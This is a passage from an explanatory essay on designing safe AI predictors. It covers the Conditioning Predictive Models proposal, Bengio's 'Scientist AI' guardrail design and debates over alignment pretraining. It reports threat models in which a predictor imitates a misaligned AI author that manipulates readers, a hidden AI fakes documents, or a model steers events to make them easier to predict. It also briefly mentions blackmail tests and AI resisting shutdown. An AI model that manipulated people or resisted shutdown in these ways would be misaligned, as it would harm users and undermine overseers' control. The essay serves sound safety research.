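One reason to leave a corpus unchanged is that a base model used to simulate people should write as they do, and people don't interrupt their web pages to cite numbered articles. Hiding the reflections and using the marker should limit the loss of realism, since the model still learns the pages as their authors wrote them. But the same network learns both kinds of text, so anyone who wants to simulate people with such a model should first test it on human dialogue.

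A commenter on the LessWrong post was also concerned about the realism of the character itself, warning that a list of pleasant-sounding values might have little to do with what real people want. The commenter suggested basing the character on an actual person. One of the researchers replied that an invented character is easier to control, and that human annotators couldn't comment on tens of millions of documents.

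Researchers also need unaltered corpora for comparison. Without the vanilla model, Minder and colleagues couldn't have measured the reflections' effect, and someone studying what a model learns about AI from ordinary web text would need one too. This is a good reason to keep training some models on unaltered text, but developers need other reasons to choose which kind to use in a product.

The most serious objection is distrust of developers. A company that can write honesty into a character from the first token can use the same method to write in loyalty to itself or to a government. Leaving the corpus alone denies developers this power, but it doesn't undo the choices they have already made. Before Minder and colleagues added anything, Dolma 3's developers had repeated documents they rated highly two to seven times, so the "untouched" corpus already reflected someone's judgement about which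 writing deserves more weight.

*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a LessWrong post whose author calls it speculative, suggests that invented documents about good AIs could also lead a model to portray an Assistant that distrusts its makers. A capable model could recognise the documents as fabrications, since nothing else in the corpus refers to them. It might then draw on a familiar character from fiction, the hero of *The Matrix*, who rebels against those who built a false world around him. The author would prefer honest training data, and gives Claude's constitution as an example because it sets out ethical principles without trying to change what Claude believes about the world.

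Commenters replied that developers could tell the model that the documents are synthetic and explain their purpose. One commenter cited a 2025 study by Slocum and colleagues, which found that the reliability of a document's source had little effect on whether a model absorbed its content. The author answered that the study used about 20 million tokens, compared with 11 billion in the pretraining experiment, and that beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge had proved brittle. Nobody in the discussion had direct evidence that such documents make a model distrustful.

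The objection is weaker against reflections than against invented news stories. A reflection follows a marker and comments on a page that already exists, so it makes no false claim about what AIs have done. A model that later worked out where its values came from would find an openly published constitution and comments that another company's model wrote and almost nobody checked.

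## Two designs for safe predictors and the neutrality they need

Minder and colleagues tried to make a model safer by giving it a character with good values. Other researchers hope to get safe and useful answers from a predictor that has no values of its own. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes steering a text predictor with carefully chosen prompts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the text predictor with a system that estimates whether claims are true. Both designs need a predictor that lacks preferences about what happens in the world. The first also needs the predictor to match its training corpus, and the second needs it to be accurate about the world, but neither design makes the predictor impartial between characters.

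### A prompt as an observation

Hubinger and colleagues assume that a capable language model predicts text by modelling the world that produced it. They compare the training data to the view from a camera. The camera is the whole process that turns events into internet documents and then into a developer's corpus. The model never observes the events, but it has to infer something about them to predict the documents.

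On this view, a prompt is an observation that a certain text exists. The model infers what sort of world would contain that text, then predicts how the text continues. Hubinger and colleagues call this conditioning. In one of their examples, the prompt includes the fact that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. With little information about him, the model may infer that he has gone home to his family, but if it has the information that he grew up in the Bay Area, it may infer that there has been an earthquake.

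Researchers could use conditioning to get better work out of a model. Hubinger and colleagues prompted a post-trained version of GPT-3.5 with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model wrote that there was no single solution, as most real articles with that title would. When the title also labeled the text as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. The label changed the kind of document the model predicted, but the report's claim to present a full solution doesn't mean that it contained one.

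A prompt can also suggest the wrong kind of document. For example, a prompt written as an alignment textbook with glowing endorsements might look like an April Fools' joke. Hubinger and colleagues consider this a minor problem, because researchers can add details that make a joke unlikely, such as a date and a reliable web address. The problem may be harder than they expected if, in Anthropic's blackmail tests, Claude did treat a company's emails as the opening of a thriller.

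### When a misaligned AI is the likeliest author

Hubinger and colleagues worry much more about prompts that suggest an AI author. An exceptionally strong game of chess was probably the work of humans in 1990, but almost certainly that of a computer by 2022. As AI improves, very good research will also become more likely to have an AI author, especially if it has a future date. A faithful predictor would then continue the text as that AI would. If the AI is misaligned, the output could be an attempt to manipulate its readers.

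A model could imitate such an AI even if the corpus contains no text by one, as long as the model can work out that one might exist. The model also doesn't have to be a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) to imitate one dangerously. Hubinger and colleagues compare such a model to a human researcher who tries hard to act as a malign superintelligence would. That researcher's advice would be untrustworthy, even though the researcher has only human abilities.

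Suppose a researcher prompts a model with the opening of a complete solution to the alignment problem, dated next year. The table lists three explanations for such a text, with invented probabilities in chances per 10,000. In the last column, the researcher has added news reports of a disaster that destroyed most of the world's chip factories, to try to make an AI author less likely. The model assigns such a disaster a probability of 1%.

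| Explanation | Solution only | Solution and disaster |
|---|---|---|
| People solve the problem | 10 | 0.1 |
| A new misaligned AI publishes a fake solution | 50 | 0.0005 |
| A hidden misaligned AI already exists and fakes all the text | 1 | 1 |
| Probability that the author is a misaligned AI | 84% | 91% |

The disaster almost rules out a new AI, but it also makes the human explanation a hundred times less likely. The hidden AI could fake the news reports as easily as the solution, so its probability stays the same and it becomes the most likely explanation. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a floor. Once a prompt is less probable than the existence of a hidden AI that could fake it, adding unlikely details makes the hidden AI a more likely explanation.

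A more accurate predictor would not remove the danger, because if a misaligned AI really is the most likely author, a model that favours human authors predicts badly.

The paper's evidence from real models is slight. A version of GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI and ended by attributing it to "an AI writer". But that model had gone through post-training, which may have taught it to describe itself as an AI.

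### Remedies and their limits

Researchers could lower the floor by training only on older text, from a time when a hidden superintelligence was much less plausible. They would then give up recent data and predictions about the future. They could instead train on recent text and prompt the model with an alternative past, but the model might treat the prompt as fiction or deception.

Developers could also remove all AI-written text from the corpus, hoping the model learns never to predict such text. They would have to catch nearly all of it. Even then, a misaligned AI could persuade people to write what it wanted, and their text would pass the filter.

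Researchers could also divide a research problem into small parts that people could plausibly finish soon, and sample a solution to each part separately. But they couldn't safely put the results into the next prompt, because a year's worth of research appearing overnight would suggest an AI author. Taking many samples also adds risk. If each has an independent probability p of imitating a misaligned AI, researchers should expect one such sample in about 1/p attempts.

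Prompts could describe a world in which developers build AI by safer methods, so that any AI author is more likely to be well-behaved. But to write such a prompt, researchers would need a good idea of what those methods are.

The simplest remedy is to ask the model for less advanced work. Hubinger and colleagues concede that conditioning can't safely produce work beyond the abilities of any conceivable human society. They also admit that, without a good remedy, the method is safe only if the future was going to be safe anyway, because an accurate model will predict misaligned AI if it is likely in the real world.

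Most of these remedies deliberately favour some authors over others. The plan needs a predictor without preferences so that the researchers' prompt determines whose writing it imitates. The prompt could not do this if the predictor treated every possible author equally.

The plan also needs a model that does more than match the corpus, since the most useful prompts describe texts unlike any in it. Given a prompt dated 2050, a model could predict a real text from 2050 or a present-day text written as if it were from 2050. Log loss on existing documents doesn't determine which one the model will predict. Hubinger and colleagues guess that the models of the time mostly predicted the present-day text.

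### Predictions that make themselves true

A predictor's answers can also affect the events it predicts. Suppose investors follow a model's forecasts of share prices. If the model forecasts a fall, they sell, and the price falls. A forecast of a rise might come true in the same way, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which forecast the model should give.

Pretraining doesn't determine whether a model will take the influence of its predictions into account, because those predictions never influenced the text it learned from. Hubinger and colleagues fear that a model might choose predictions that make the world easier to predict, and they point out that "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones".

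One remedy they propose is to ask the model about a world in which people have agreed, after a random draw, not to look at its answer. But they conclude that prompts probably need to describe a world with no powerful AI systems, because other AI systems might work out what the answer would have been and act on it.

### Estimating whether a claim is true

Bengio, a computer scientist, and his co-authors accept that a base model has no goals. They object to relying on one because it imitates people, who do have goals and sometimes deceive others to achieve them. Developers can't foresee every context, so they can't be sure which persona a model will portray. Telling it to write only true statements doesn't solve this, because people who promise to tell the truth sometimes lie or make mistakes.

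Their alternative, the Scientist AI, has two parts. A world model generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability that a claim is true. The system averages over the plausible theories instead of picking one, giving more weight to theories that are shorter and explain the data better. If two equally weighted theories put the chance of harm from a drug at 1% and 41%, the system's estimate is 21%.

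The difference from text prediction is clearest when most of the text comes from people with a stake in what it claims. Suppose a corpus contains ten web pages about a cough remedy. Nine are by sellers who say it works, and one describes an independent trial in which it failed. Nine times in ten, a text predictor that matches this corpus will produce a claim that the remedy works.

Suppose the Scientist AI starts with a 50% probability that the remedy works and has learned that sellers claim it does whether or not that is true. The sellers' pages then don't change the probability, no matter how many there are. If the trial was four times as likely to fail with a useless remedy as with an effective one, its failure lowers the probability to 20%.

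*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a mathematical version of the design. Before training, a program would sort all the data into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, the output of computer programs and proven results would count as facts. Almost everything else would become a "communication act", a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards would be recorded only as something its website stated in 2025.

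When a record contains a claim, the system must consider both the claim's truth and the author's motives as possible causes of the record. One fact about a chemical can explain what hundreds of sources wrote about it, so a system that represents the fact should explain the records better than one that treats each statement separately. A seller's wish for customers helps explain an advertisement, but it gives the system no reason to promote the product. Likewise, the system treats a story about an AI that resists shutdown as evidence of what a writer wrote, not as an example to imitate.

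This approach would also change how a predictor responds to a suspicious alignment paper. A text predictor that infers that the author is misaligned will continue the paper as that author would. The Scientist AI, asked whether the paper's solution works, should treat the author's likely misalignment as a reason for doubt.

It is uncertain whether training would produce such a system. Hubinger and colleagues assume that researchers can condition a model only on observations, because nobody has a reliable way to extract the model's information about the facts behind them. The Scientist AI needs progress on that problem. In subjects with few direct measurements, it might learn to estimate what a respected expert would write instead of what is true. The two would differ only where the experts are wrong, and the data might contain few clear examples of such errors.

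In 2026, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that their design only partly solves this problem. They assume the system can apply the distinction to new subjects, and they leave that assumption for researchers to test. Researchers could compare the system's answers about a claim with its answers about what people say on the subject. They could also check that its estimates stay the same across paraphrases and translations of the claim.

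### Keeping preferences out of the predictor

The 2026 paper calls the predictor "disinterested" because its training must never reward it for the effects of its answers. The data stay fixed during training, and developers must not choose between versions of the predictor based on what happened after those versions were released. Ordinary pretraining on a fixed corpus comes close to meeting these conditions, but reinforcement learning from users' reactions does not.

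Bengio and colleagues also give a formal condition, consequence-invariance. Roughly, if two futures were equally likely before the predictor had any influence, swapping them must make no difference to how it is trained. In one of their examples, a counter moves one step left or right at a time, and the predictor's forecasts influence it. Any forecast between 25% and 75% for a step to the right makes itself true. If b(z) is the forecast minus 50% when the counter is at z, a predictor that meets the condition must satisfy

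b(−z) = −b(z).

To steer the counter to 5, a predictor would have to push it right from both 3 and −3, which would violate the equation. But it could still steer the counter to 0 by pushing it left from 3 and right from −3. So the condition rules out preferring one of two mirror-image outcomes to the other, but it allows some other preferences.

The design puts the necessary preferences in a separate guardrail. Designers name a harmful event, and the system compares how likely that event is if it releases an answer with how likely it is if it withholds the answer. *The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, the Montreal organisation developing the system, gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work, but also a 30% chance that releasing this answer would cause serious harm, so the system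 withholds it.

The paper's main theorem concerns the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that causes too much harm even with the guardrail. It states that

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar loss, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. The proof is short once we assume that C is limited. It is harder to show that both numbers are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

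They use a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to illustrate why R might be small. To severely harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But the errors might not be independent, because a single false belief about how people become dependent on a chatbot could cause thousands of them at once. The theorem still holds in that case, since it doesn't assume independence, but R could be far larger than the illustration suggests.

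### From design to working system

The 2025 paper proposed starting with a guardrail made by fine-tuning an existing model, then training a full Scientist AI from scratch. It noted that researchers had tried the proposed theory-generating methods only in narrow subjects, with theories short enough for a small network to produce.

The 2026 paper lists requirements for the program that sorts the data but doesn't provide a finished version, and it leaves testing with real data to future work. It also says that the predictor should not start from a pretrained language model, although experiments that start from one could provide useful evidence. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help train and evaluate the system's core components at scale. The safety case in these papers therefore rests on the design rather than on results from a finished system.

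### Values and missing evidence

A Scientist AI could estimate how a rent cap would affect rents, evictions and the number of new homes, but these estimates would not determine how much a tenant's security should count against a landlord's income. Bengio and colleagues say the system is not guaranteed to reach moral truth, and leave the definition of harm to people. LawZero adds that the predictor can estimate whether an action violates a moral principle but does not care about the principle.

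Considering several interpretations of "harm" would make the guardrail more cautious, but not necessarily fairer, because the weight of each interpretation would presumably depend partly on how people in the corpus use the word. The guardrail also relies on the assumption that withholding an answer is the safer choice. The 2026 paper concedes that this isn't always true, for example when a patient urgently needs a warning about a drug.

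The system would still learn from a selected corpus. The 2026 paper describes its starting assumptions as "epistemically neutral", meaning that they favour simple theories and not particular outcomes. It also requires that nobody has chosen the data to steer the results, but offers no way to prevent someone from doing so. Whoever decides which records count as facts can also influence the results, because the system accepts those records as true.

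Treating texts as evidence corrects some of the faults of a text predictor. The system could learn to ignore duplicate pages and discount biased sources. Its mathematical model also includes the process that selects the data. In principle, the system could therefore infer that a group has left few records and become less certain about that group, but it still couldn't recover experiences that nobody recorded.

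### Questions about characters

Some questions about characters have no answer outside the stories. If a story breaks off just before an AI learns of its shutdown, there is no fact about whether the AI will resist. The Scientist AI would need a question with a definite answer, such as how likely a writer is to continue the story with resistance. For the toy corpus, a good estimate would be 60%, the same as a base model's prediction.

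The advantage is that the system could keep this question separate from whether a real AI system will resist shutdown. Test results and records of the real system's behaviour would be much better evidence for the second question than fiction. A base model given a short prompt about an AI may draw on both fiction and factual records without distinguishing them.

A developer who wants a chatbot still has to decide how its character should behave, and can't derive that decision from estimates of what is true. The developer might use an ordinary language model as the chatbot and the Scientist AI only as a guardrail. The guardrail could block some harmful actions, but it wouldn't change the chatbot's character.
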